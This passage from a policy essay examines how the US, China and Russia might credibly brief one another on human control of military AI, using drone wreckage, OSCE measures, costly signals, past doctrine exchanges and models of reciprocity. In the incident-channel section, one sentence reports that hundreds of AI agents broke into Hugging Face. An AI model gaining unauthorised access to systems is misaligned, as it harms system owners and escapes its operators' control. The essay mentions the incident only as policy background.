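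Russia could reply that a program on board was the higher control system, though press accounts of the wreckage mention only navigation and target recognition. An outsider can test little beyond the specific promise that someone or something could switch the weapon off. Müller's advice to treat a gap between doctrine and posture as information is of little use when the doctrine is too loose for a gap to appear.

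The evidence comes mainly from one side of a war. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report, attributes the claim to the Ukrainian military and its investigators, who examined the wreckage from this attack and several others. They have an obvious interest in the conclusion. Still, a missing antenna is a simple physical finding, and Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that Russian V2U drones recovered in late 2025 also lacked external communications systems.

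Experts disagree on what to call the July attack. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Times that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. The weapons specialist writing in Salon considers the targeting less than fully autonomous, because people chose the petrol station and the software only chose where to hit it. A Russian briefer could use the second description to say, with some justification, that a human selected the target. Listeners would have to ask whether "target" meant the station or its tank.

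Other governments' policies would not be much easier to test. Ukraine's defence ministry says that successful strikes using AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, and that a human makes the decision to use the technology. The statement about human decisions is also true of the Russians who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone. Ukrainian operators usually differ in that they designate the target before the software takes over, but the ministry's statement omits this.

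American policy would not necessarily forbid a drone without an antenna either. An article in War on the Rocks argues that human judgment matters when someone authorises force, before launch. On that view, "in the loop" wrongly implies continuous supervision, which many older weapons never had.

The comparison was possible only because Ukrainians had the wreckage and Russia had left the computer unencrypted. American and Chinese analysts will rarely have either advantage in peacetime, and Russia can encrypt the next version. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes that how much control humans have depends on a system's design, how an army deploys it and whether an operator can intervene. Wreckage is good evidence of design, but it can't show how often operators with a link used it.

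### Miotto's plan to adapt the Vienna Document

Since rivals will rarely be able to examine one another's software, Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, proposes concentrating on measures that don't require it. He thinks states are unlikely to accept inspections because they would expose weaknesses in their systems. Researchers also disagree about how to test military AI properly, so an inspector might not learn much anyway. He doesn't expect the OSCE states to amend the Vienna Document soon, given Russia's war against Ukraine, so he suggests voluntary measures based on its existing provisions:

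- *Defence planning.* In their annual exchange under Chapter II, states would add information about AI budgets, research, weapons that use AI, and any new doctrine for them.
- *Doctrine seminars.* Officers and officials would discuss this information at the existing seminars, at the annual review meeting and on study visits. States outside the OSCE region could set up something similar.
- *Hazardous incidents.* If a system malfunctioned, a designated contact would quickly explain what had happened, and an affected state could ask for clarification. States would also record the place, the equipment and the type of failure in a shared collection, and discuss the cases later.
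- *Equipment demonstrations.* A state that deployed a new type of major weapon using AI would show it to the others and explain how it improved on older equipment. They could discuss what they had seen at later meetings.

Miotto finds a precedent in cyber security. Between 2013 and 2016, the OSCE states, which include Russia and the United States, adopted 16 voluntary measures that included exchanging information on cyber doctrine. This is decent evidence that rivals will exchange doctrine while keeping their software secret, but it doesn't show that the information they exchange is accurate.

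His incident measures look the most useful. They need no access to software, and as incidents accumulated over several years, analysts could compare each explanation with earlier briefings. But the measures depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the People's Liberation Army refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

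The equipment demonstrations rest on a more doubtful assumption. Miotto suggests that a state could show an armoured vehicle that uses AI to plan its route, without revealing the algorithm or training data, and that this would give visitors some insight into how the state intends to use military AI. He reasons that when a neighbour deploys an AI-guided surveillance drone at the border, officers care more about why it is there than how well its software works.

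That is reasonable for a surveillance drone, whose purpose others can partly infer from its location, but much less convincing for human control. Visitors would see what the vehicle did on one day, under conditions their hosts chose. They could confirm that an approval button existed, but not that crews would have to press it in a war. A vehicle that only planned its route during the demonstration might also have software for choosing targets.

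A demonstration would be more informative if the visitors could interfere with it. For example, they might choose when the hosts cut a drone's radio link, then watch whether the drone waits, returns or carries on. The hosts could keep the code secret, but the result would apply only to the software installed that day.

Miotto also leaves out the Vienna Document's rules on observing exercises, which he expects states to find too intrusive. He is probably right, but leaving them out removes one of the few chances to see how crews use the equipment. His plan covers only the kinds of equipment in the Document, which do not include warships or nuclear command systems. The United States and China would need to add at least warships, since their forces mostly encounter each other at sea and in the air above it.

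### Making a false briefing more expensive

A state can also make its briefing more credible by taking steps that would hurt it more if it were lying. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI. Its proposals concern AI in general, and some suit a military briefing better than others.

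Public commitments are the easiest to make. CSET's examples include policy statements, votes in international bodies and promises to test AI models. But the United States recently voted against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons after two years of supporting such resolutions, without any obvious penalty. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Their paper concerns a future in which AI gives the United States overwhelming power, but the same doubt applies to a drone policy. However, they also cite a survey experiment that found public disapproval could make assurances credible.

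Domestic rules are somewhat better evidence, because other people at home depend on them. A government that tells China one rule and teaches its own soldiers another has to hide the second from the soldiers' families, their lawyers and anyone who investigates an accident. Legislation is also harder to reverse than an order. President Trump replaced his predecessor's guidance on AI and nuclear weapons without Congress, but he would need Congress to repeal the clause on the same subject in the defence act for 2025.

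Spending can be misleading. CSET mentions large investments in testing facilities, but an army planning to remove human approval also needs test ranges. Patell and Guest add that a state planning to break its word is willing to pay such a cost because it expects to gain from being believed.

Spending is better evidence of honesty when it goes on something only an honest army needs. Suppose an army keeps 600 drones ready to fly at once, and one operator can approve targets for six of them. It needs 100 operators on duty, or 300 across three shifts. At $100,000 each, they cost $30 million a year. An honest army would pay this anyway, while a lying army that needed only 30 people to launch its drones would spend $27 million of that just to appear honest. But a great power could easily afford this, and could give the operators other jobs once a war began.

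The most promising signals are restraints that a lying state would have to undo before it could fight as it intended. CSET suggests different design principles for AI systems as an example of a cost that a state can recover by keeping its word. A drone's firing circuit, for instance, could be built into a component that software cannot alter and work only after receiving a coded signal from an operator. To remove that approval step, workers would have to refit each drone, and foreign intelligence might notice. Quek found that recoverable costs can work even when they are small.

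Jamming means this restraint would badly weaken honest armies too. Russia and Ukraine added autonomous targeting partly because drones kept losing contact with their operators, and a drone that needed a signal to attack would be useless whenever that happened. Few armies preparing for such a war would accept this limit. It is more practical for an air-defence battery, where a cable can connect the officer to the launcher, but the state's rivals would still have to worry about batteries it had not shown them. Patell and Guest describe the same difficulty with powerful AI, since a state has to prove both that its known systems are safe and that it has no secret ones.

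An easier option is to keep records of approvals that nobody can secretly change. Each day, a state could send its rivals a mathematical fingerprint of that day's records, which reveals nothing about their contents. If one of its weapons later hit the wrong target, the state could release the relevant record, and its rivals could check that it matched the fingerprint. An army that wanted to lie would have to forge approvals every day, before it knew which ones it would need. A matching record would not prove that an officer had thought about the target. No government has publicly agreed to try this method with a rival. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that governments and companies should fund research on such methods, because without them fear of being overtaken will lead to more corner-cutting on safety.

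### Open and closed governments

American officials who gave a false briefing would risk more than Chinese or Russian ones, because legislators, auditors and journalists could expose them. A Chinese general who misdescribes his army's rules has much less to fear from the press or the National People's Congress. Washington could therefore fairly object to a scheme that relied on public promises and domestic law to deter false briefings.

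The objection is a strong one, but the same risk makes an American statement more credible. A Chinese government that sincerely wanted to reassure Washington would gain less credibility by passing a law, because American analysts would assume that the Party could ignore it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says more generally that the ability to send costly signals varies with the context. China and Russia would do better with physical evidence, such as a demonstration in which visitors can cut the link, or approval records that neither government can alter later.

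Openness has another drawback for the United States. Its companies and officials sometimes contradict one another in public, as Anduril's marketing and its chief executive did over who makes the final decision to attack. CSET warns that signals about democratic values can expose Washington to charges of hypocrisy, and a detailed public rule on military AI would do the same whenever a unit broke it. Chinese listeners might then conclude that the whole briefing had been false, even if the unit had only been careless.

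A policy can change even in a country with a free press and an active legislature. Patell and Guest point out that most models of costly signals assume a state's aims stay the same, whereas officials and their intentions change. They think continuing diplomacy can help by renewing earlier assurances. A new president can largely rewrite American policy, so Chinese officers may have better evidence of the current rules than of whether those rules will survive the next election.

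## Getting the rival to brief in return

In the months before April 2014, the Pentagon explained to Chinese military leaders how it would defend American computer networks and how it might attack an adversary's. David Sanger reported the briefing in the New York Times article *U.S. Tries Candor to Assure China on Cyberattacks*. American officials had hoped that China would describe its own cyber units in return, but it had not done so by the time of his report.

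Reciprocity means that each side discloses something comparable to what it receives. It is a separate problem from honesty, because an American general could give an accurate, checkable briefing on military AI and receive nothing in return. Rivals have briefed each other on their doctrines in pairs and small groups since the 1980s, and their experience gives a fair idea of when the other side reciprocates.

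### American and Soviet chiefs trade visits

Admiral William Crowe, Powell's predecessor as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, received Akhromeyev at the Pentagon in December 1987, while Gorbachev was in Washington to sign the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In March 1988 the American defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, spent two days with Yazov in Bern. Carlucci wanted to know why Soviet forces still looked built to attack if their doctrine was now defensive.

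The visits that summer matched closely. In July, Akhromeyev toured American bases as Crowe's guest, boarded an aircraft carrier and inspected a B-1 bomber. He also made his admission about the Soviet preference for the offensive that month. In August, Carlucci's Soviet hosts let him climb into their newest bomber, which NATO called the Blackjack, and he asked officers at the General Staff's academy his question about doctrine.

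Trading one bomber for another is obviously fair, but a fair return for an explanation of doctrine is much harder to judge. The visits probably helped because each side could see the other giving up something similar on the same trip.

The talks also led to a practical agreement on preventing dangerous military activities, which Crowe and Moiseyev, Akhromeyev's successor, signed in June 1989. It covered troops who stray into the other side's territory, lasers that could injure people, interference with command networks, and areas where both forces should take special care. A joint commission of the two militaries would meet every year to review it. An agreement on military AI could cover much the same dangers.

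Moscow had good reasons to reciprocate in those years. It wanted the West to believe its claim about doctrine, the two armed forces had comparable equipment to show, and the men at the briefings could order their own staffs to cooperate. China had none of these reasons to reciprocate on cyber operations in 2014.

### Why China did not answer in 2014

Sanger reported that the Pentagon wanted to calm Chinese fears about its plan to expand its cyber forces to 6,000 people by the end of 2016. When Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel visited Beijing in April 2014, he raised the fact that China had not briefed the US in return. On the same trip his hosts showed him their aircraft carrier, the *Liaoning*, so they were willing to be open about some things. But a carrier is impressive and already visible to satellites, while China did not publicly acknowledge the cyber units that Washington most wanted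 to hear about.

A candid Chinese briefing would also have come close to a confession, because the United States was accusing those units of stealing from American companies. In May the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking, and China responded by suspending the two countries' working group on cyber issues. China may also have thought it had little to learn from the Pentagon, because Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked a great deal about American cyber operations the year before.

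A year later China said in a defence white paper that it would speed up the development of a cyber force. This partly answered one of Washington's questions, but China gave the answer to the whole world, and nobody has shown that the American briefing prompted it. No public evidence shows whether the briefing calmed anyone in Beijing.

### Notices by memorandum

In November 2014 the two defence ministries agreed on a more modest arrangement. Their memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities includes an annex on policy and strategy developments. Under it, each ministry would voluntarily tell the other about important changes, such as a new official strategy. In 2015 the ministries added an annex on communicating in a crisis.

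The memorandum's terms are the same for both sides, but the United States had more to report. It regularly publishes defence strategies, nuclear reviews and service doctrines, while China published general defence white papers in 2015 and 2019. A promise to announce new policies doesn't oblige a state to have a written policy that it can show to foreigners. The main Chinese papers on military AI contain only general rules.

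Outsiders can't easily judge compliance because the ministries don't publish a list of the notices. There have been some good signs outside the memorandum. When China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, the Pentagon said it had received some advance notice and welcomed the notice. But this covered a single launch, and launches are the easiest thing to announce because other countries will see them.

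### The five nuclear powers

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have met since 2009 to discuss nuclear policy. China led their work on a glossary of nuclear terms, which they published in 2015 after several years of negotiation. At a meeting in Beijing in 2019 they agreed to explain their doctrines to one another, and continued the discussion in London the next year.

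Each government prefers to discuss the part of its policy that looks best. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 it proposed that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states sign a treaty to that effect. The United States will not make that promise and wants to hear about the size and purpose of China's growing arsenal, which China keeps secret. Both governments would call the discussion they want an exchange on doctrine. A similar dispute arose over a naval seminar in 1991, when each superpower wanted to discuss the forces in which the other was stronger.

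Washington had no more success when it dealt with China alone. In November 2023 the two countries held their first talks on nuclear arms control in several years. American officials said afterwards that China had not taken up their proposals for reducing risks, and in July 2024 China suspended the talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

| Exchange | What the United States gave | What it received |
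|---|---|---|
| Visits with the Soviet Union, 1987–89 | Tours of bases, a carrier and a bomber | A tour of a bomber, an admission about past doctrine, and talks that led to an agreement |
| Cyber briefing to China, 2014 | An account of its doctrine for defence and attack | No comparable briefing |
| Memorandum with China, 2014 | A voluntary promise to report policy changes | The same promise, from a government that publishes less |
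| Talks among the five nuclear powers | An account of a doctrine it had mostly published | China's promise on first use, but little about its arsenal |

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised another round of nuclear talks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, they issued a declaration promising dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The report calls three-way negotiations unfair and unrealistic for now, because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the result as an agreement to keep talking.

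A smaller power can reasonably say that disclosing how many weapons it has would harm it more than it would harm a larger rival, since it has fewer to lose. Having fewer weapons is a weaker excuse for refusing to explain who approves a strike.

### The OSCE's cyber measures

The OSCE states adopted eleven voluntary measures on cyber security in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. Under one measure, they agreed to share information on their national organisation, strategies, policies and programmes for cyber security, with each state deciding how much to share. Under others, they agreed to name contact points, provide lists of the terms they use, and send experts to meetings at least three times a year.

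The states have done the administrative parts well. Nearly all of them have named contact points, and the OSCE checks whether those people respond to test messages. Some states have also volunteered to promote a particular measure and help others carry it out. Meeting three times a year is much better than holding a doctrine seminar every five years, because an expert who promises an answer in spring can expect someone to ask for it in autumn.

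It is much less clear how much the states have told one another about cyber doctrine. Most of the exchanges are not public, and a state can comply fully by sending its published strategy, without explaining when its armed forces may attack a foreign network. The measures came before some of the worst cyber attacks in Europe, including the NotPetya attack of 2017, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military. They evidently did not restrain Russia, though measures of this kind could hardly be expected to.

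In October 2016, President Obama used the U.S.-Russia hotline to warn Putin about election interference, as War on the Rocks recounts. The two countries had agreed in 2013 that their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which date from 1987, could also handle cyber crises. The OSCE had more contact points because of its wider membership, but Obama used the direct line for this urgent warning.

### The American and Chinese AI dialogue

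American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, which also included the Commerce Department. The foreign ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, led the Chinese side, which also included the science ministry and other civilian agencies. Neither government listed military officers among its delegates. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. No second round followed under President Biden.

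Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Governments with opposed military aims can share that interest fairly easily, but it has little to do with explaining their forces to each other.

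The next talks took place in September at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, a few days before Xi's state visit. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead their countries' trade negotiations, ran the talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. According to War on the Rocks, Bessent said the purpose was to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the presidents then endorsed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and set the next round for November.

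China disclosed little about the arrangements. On 8 October a reporter asked its foreign ministry when the China-US AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman suggested asking the competent authorities, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a notice on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. An exchange on those practices could include the military rules that a doctrine briefing would cover, but Bessent spoke mainly about the models that companies release.

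The leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent later described their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that experts still lacked concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or widen a war.

A separate round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the date and were preparing for it through the trade talks. They were still discussing the agenda and who would attend. By early December there was no clear public account of the meeting. It may have taken place quietly or been postponed, so nobody outside the two governments can say with confidence whether they met the November deadline or whether any military officers attended.

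### What the incident channel would cover

The incident channel is the closest thing the two governments have to a practical AI agreement, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Several American analysts suggested possible rules to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. This was a realistic concern because that July, hundreds of agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other.

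Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, set the threshold at serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. She thought both presidents should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

None of these suggestions clearly covers a military drone that crosses a border after losing its signal. If the channel's staff come from AI safety institutes, they may not know which unit launched the drone or what its orders were, and would have to find an officer who did. A drone incident might belong under the two countries' planned memorandum on military crisis communication, so the governments should decide in advance which channel to use. Otherwise one side might send its warning to an office that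 cannot answer it.

Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government that reports a malfunction reveals a weakness to its rival, and it will soon stop reporting if the rival exploits or publicises the information. The channel therefore depends on reciprocity as much as a briefing does. If the United States reports five incidents in a year and China reports none, American officials will have to decide whether China had no incidents, did not notice them, or chose not to report them.

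### Formats that researchers have proposed

The most detailed proposals for exchanges on military AI come from *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. Horowitz and Scharre suggested that militaries talk directly to one another about AI and be more open about how they test it. They also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the American and Soviet navies used from 1972. In addition, they suggested that states mark autonomous vehicles to identify them and exclude them from certain areas.

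An incidents agreement would give officers concrete things to explain. A navy could describe how its uncrewed boats respond when another ship approaches, and its rival could check this at sea within days. Marks showing whether a drone has an operator are less promising, since the same drone can fly with or without one on the same mission, and a state at war would have good reasons to paint over the marks.

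Puscas's second paper for UNIDIR takes a multilateral approach, which gives a say to smaller countries that could be hit by stray weapons even if they never build any. A discussion among so many states would probably start with general information and common terms, because few governments will describe their approval rules to such a large group.

Brookings has focused mostly on the United States and China. It ran unofficial talks on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing for several years, and in 2024 the two published a glossary of AI terms. Its scholars expect modest results from the official dialogue. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a small agreement could support later ones. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about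 them within its own system.

In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation in California, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues examined the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The measures they considered range from promises not to use AI for certain nuclear functions to better ways of communicating in a crisis. Such promises are easy to make but nearly impossible for a rival to check. But the subject is suited to a briefing because no government wants its rival to launch over a software error, so the two sides' interests overlap more than they do on ordinary weapons.

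| Format | What each side would give | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents agreement (CNAS) | Rules for encounters, and a yearly review | Covers only forces that meet each other |
| Multilateral exchange (UNIDIR) | General information on policy | States share little with so many listeners |
| Discussion of risks (Brookings and Georgetown scholars) | Its view of what could go wrong | Can avoid the state's own forces |
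| Nuclear command measures (Institute for Security and Technology) | Limits on AI, and crisis communication | Rivals cannot check the limits |

Joint table-top exercises are another option, listed among possible confidence-building measures in the 2023 workshop proceedings by Shoker and colleagues. Two teams of officers receive the same imaginary incident and have to say what they would do. It is much harder for one side to listen and say nothing, because the exercise stops unless both teams move. Officers might play a fictitious version of their rules, but they would need to keep it consistent through several hours of questioning. Players might still learn little about the other side's intentions, since those in the 1986 RAND games mostly ignored evidence about them.

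The air-defence problem described earlier, with 80 objects and one stray patrol aircraft, would suit an exercise of this kind. It is a better starting point than nuclear command, where officers would have to refuse most of the interesting questions.

### Speaking first or at the same time

In 2014 the Pentagon briefed first and hoped its rival would brief in return. Having both sides brief at the same time, as a cautious government might prefer, solves less of the problem than one might think.

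Suppose two governments meet repeatedly. At each meeting a government loses $c$ by disclosing its own rules and gains $v$ by hearing the other's. There is a probability $p$ that a further meeting will follow, unless one side fails to answer, in which case the meetings end. The government that speaks second can save $c$ by keeping quiet, but then it gives up every later meeting, each worth $v-c$. It can expect $p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = p/(1-p)$ of them, so it should answer if

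$$c \le \frac{p}{1-p}(v-c), \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \ge \frac{c}{v}.$$

If a side gains 3 from hearing its rival's rules and loses 1 by disclosing its own, a one in three chance of another meeting is enough to get it to brief in return. If it loses 2.5, the chance has to be at least 83%. If it loses more by disclosing than it gains from hearing the rival's rules, no schedule of meetings will get it to brief in return.

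China may well be in the last position, since it can already read the main American rules and its habit of secrecy makes disclosure harder for it. To get a briefing in return, Washington would have to raise $v$ by offering something unpublished, such as the number of waivers granted last year, or reduce $c$ by asking for something less sensitive.

The condition is the same for a simultaneous exchange, because each government can still save $c$ by handing over an empty document and still loses the later meetings if it does. Speaking in turn has a small advantage, because the first speaker can't wait to hear the other side before deciding to keep quiet. But it also lets the second speaker adjust its answer to match the first, or spend its time rebutting it.

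A mixed procedure would avoid most of this. The two delegations could exchange short written answers to the same questions on the same morning, so neither could copy the other. Officers could then explain the answers aloud, with the two countries alternating who goes first at each meeting. The questions should be specific enough for both sides to recognise a non-answer, since the calculation assumes that they can tell whether the rival has answered.

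Briefing in small instalments also helps. If a government offers its whole policy at once, the rival can take it and give nothing back. Covering one subject at each meeting, perhaps starting with what drones do after they lose contact, puts only that subject at risk. The two sides should not announce which meeting will be the last, because neither would have a reason to reciprocate at that one, and both might then doubt that the other will reciprocate at the one before. The meetings also have to be fairly close together, because few officials will give up something now for a reply in five years.

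### Two states, three or many

If the United States, China and Russia all brief one another, each gives one briefing and receives two, so it learns more in return for the same disclosure. But that disclosure also reaches a second rival, which makes it more damaging. The threat to stop briefing a country that doesn't reciprocate also becomes weaker, because Russia would be unlikely to stop briefing China just because China had failed to brief the United States.

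China's foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to continue its dialogue with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 25 November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI, according to United Daily News's *中荷外長會晤 雙方認可有必要開展人工智慧國際合作*.

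Washington prefers to deal only with Beijing. VOA quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Global Times reports that he calls the United States and China the only leading players. That approach leaves out Russia, which has used drones with autonomous targeting in a war and so has more recent experience to explain than either country.

Actual briefings probably work better between two countries than in a larger group. In Vienna in 2016, American and Russian generals spoke before dozens of delegations and directed much of what they said at the audience. Meeting privately doesn't guarantee honesty, but it removes one reason to perform. An American officer also needs to tell Chinese listeners different things from Russian ones, since American and Chinese forces meet mainly at sea and in the air, while Russia and NATO share a long land border.

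The strongest argument for a larger group is that it can survive a quarrel between two members. The OSCE's cyber experts have other states to talk to when Washington and Moscow are not talking to each other. States could sensibly agree on terms and questions in a large group and give their answers in pairs. If China, Russia and the United States used the same air-defence scenario in each pair, they could compare the answers they received. Russia would then run some risk of being found out if it told China that an officer approves each target and told the United States something else.

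### Who should lead

The US military has the knowledge, but its contacts with China have often broken down. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, China cancelled calls between theatre commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended several civilian channels, including climate talks. Climate talks resumed within months, but high-level military contacts did not resume until the end of 2023.

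The American and Soviet navies had a better record. Their officers met each year to review incidents at sea, and continued to meet through most of the crises of the late Cold War. Their subject was narrow, and both had a practical reason to attend because their ships could be hit. China seems to regard military talks more as a favour it can withdraw when Washington offends it, which gives civilian leadership an advantage it did not have with Moscow.

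Bessent and He are about as senior as leaders of a regular dialogue could be, and they meet often because of trade. But neither commands any forces, and when Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on television, he gave several versions that would permit different weapons, which a defence official might have noticed. The link with trade also makes it tempting to use safety information to bargain over tariffs. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that disputes such as chip exports be kept in separate meetings, TAG24 reported.

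The best arrangement is probably for civilians to run the channel and officers to do the explaining. A few officers who write or apply the rules on AI weapons could join the existing dialogue for a half-day session. Because the session would be part of a civilian meeting, Beijing might be slower to cancel it if relations worsened.

The two delegations need not come from the same kind of institution. The Americans put their Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the State Department, while the Soviets put theirs in the defence ministry, according to War on the Rocks. But each side needs to send someone who can answer questions or get answers quickly. This may be harder for China, because the Chinese officers who regularly meet Americans come from an office for international military cooperation and may know little about how a drone unit works beyond what is in their prepared text. Washington could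 ask for an officer from an operational department and offer one of its own.

### When an unanswered briefing is worth giving

The 2014 briefing is easy to mock, because the Pentagon explained itself and got nothing back. But a government can benefit when its rival understands it correctly, even if it learns nothing in return. Let $g$ be that benefit and $q$ the chance that the rival answers. The briefing is then worth giving if

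$$g + qv > c.$$

Suppose a government sees a 2% chance each year that a rival will mistake one of its stray drones for an attack, and estimates the damage at 1,000 units. A briefing that removed a quarter of that chance would be worth 5 units a year. If the lost secrecy is worth 3 units, the government should brief even if it is sure the rival won't brief in return. If the lost secrecy is worth 8 units and a briefing in return would be worth 10, it should brief only if it sees at least a 30% chance of getting one.

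The rival has to believe the briefing for $g$ to be large. A general assurance that people control the weapons would remove very little of the 2%. An explanation that certain drones turn back when they lose contact would do more, because the rival's officers can check it the next time one strays, and because the government giving the briefing would gain little by misleading them. Washington should therefore explain its rules for encounters at sea, radio calls before firing and the behaviour of lost drones even if the rival offers nothing in return, but explain how it approves new weapons only in exchange for a briefing from the rival.

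Officials can't trade information they have already given away. If they expect the rival to stay silent, they should decide beforehand which subjects they would explain anyway and hold back the rest until the rival has answered something.

A rival's refusal to brief is weak evidence that its rules are bad, and an analyst would be wrong to treat it as an admission. A habitually secretive state refuses to discuss good rules almost as often as bad ones. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that Chinese drone units require an officer's approval for each target. He expects China to decline a briefing 80% of the time if the units require approval and 90% of the time if they don't. After a refusal, his estimate falls only to 37%.

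A rival that does not brief in return may still reveal its concerns through its questions. If Chinese officers at an American briefing asked nothing about the approval process but asked repeatedly whether a ship's defences fire by themselves during an exercise, the Americans would learn which encounter worried the Chinese. They could then offer a second session on that subject alone, and China would have a better reason to respond with its own briefing.
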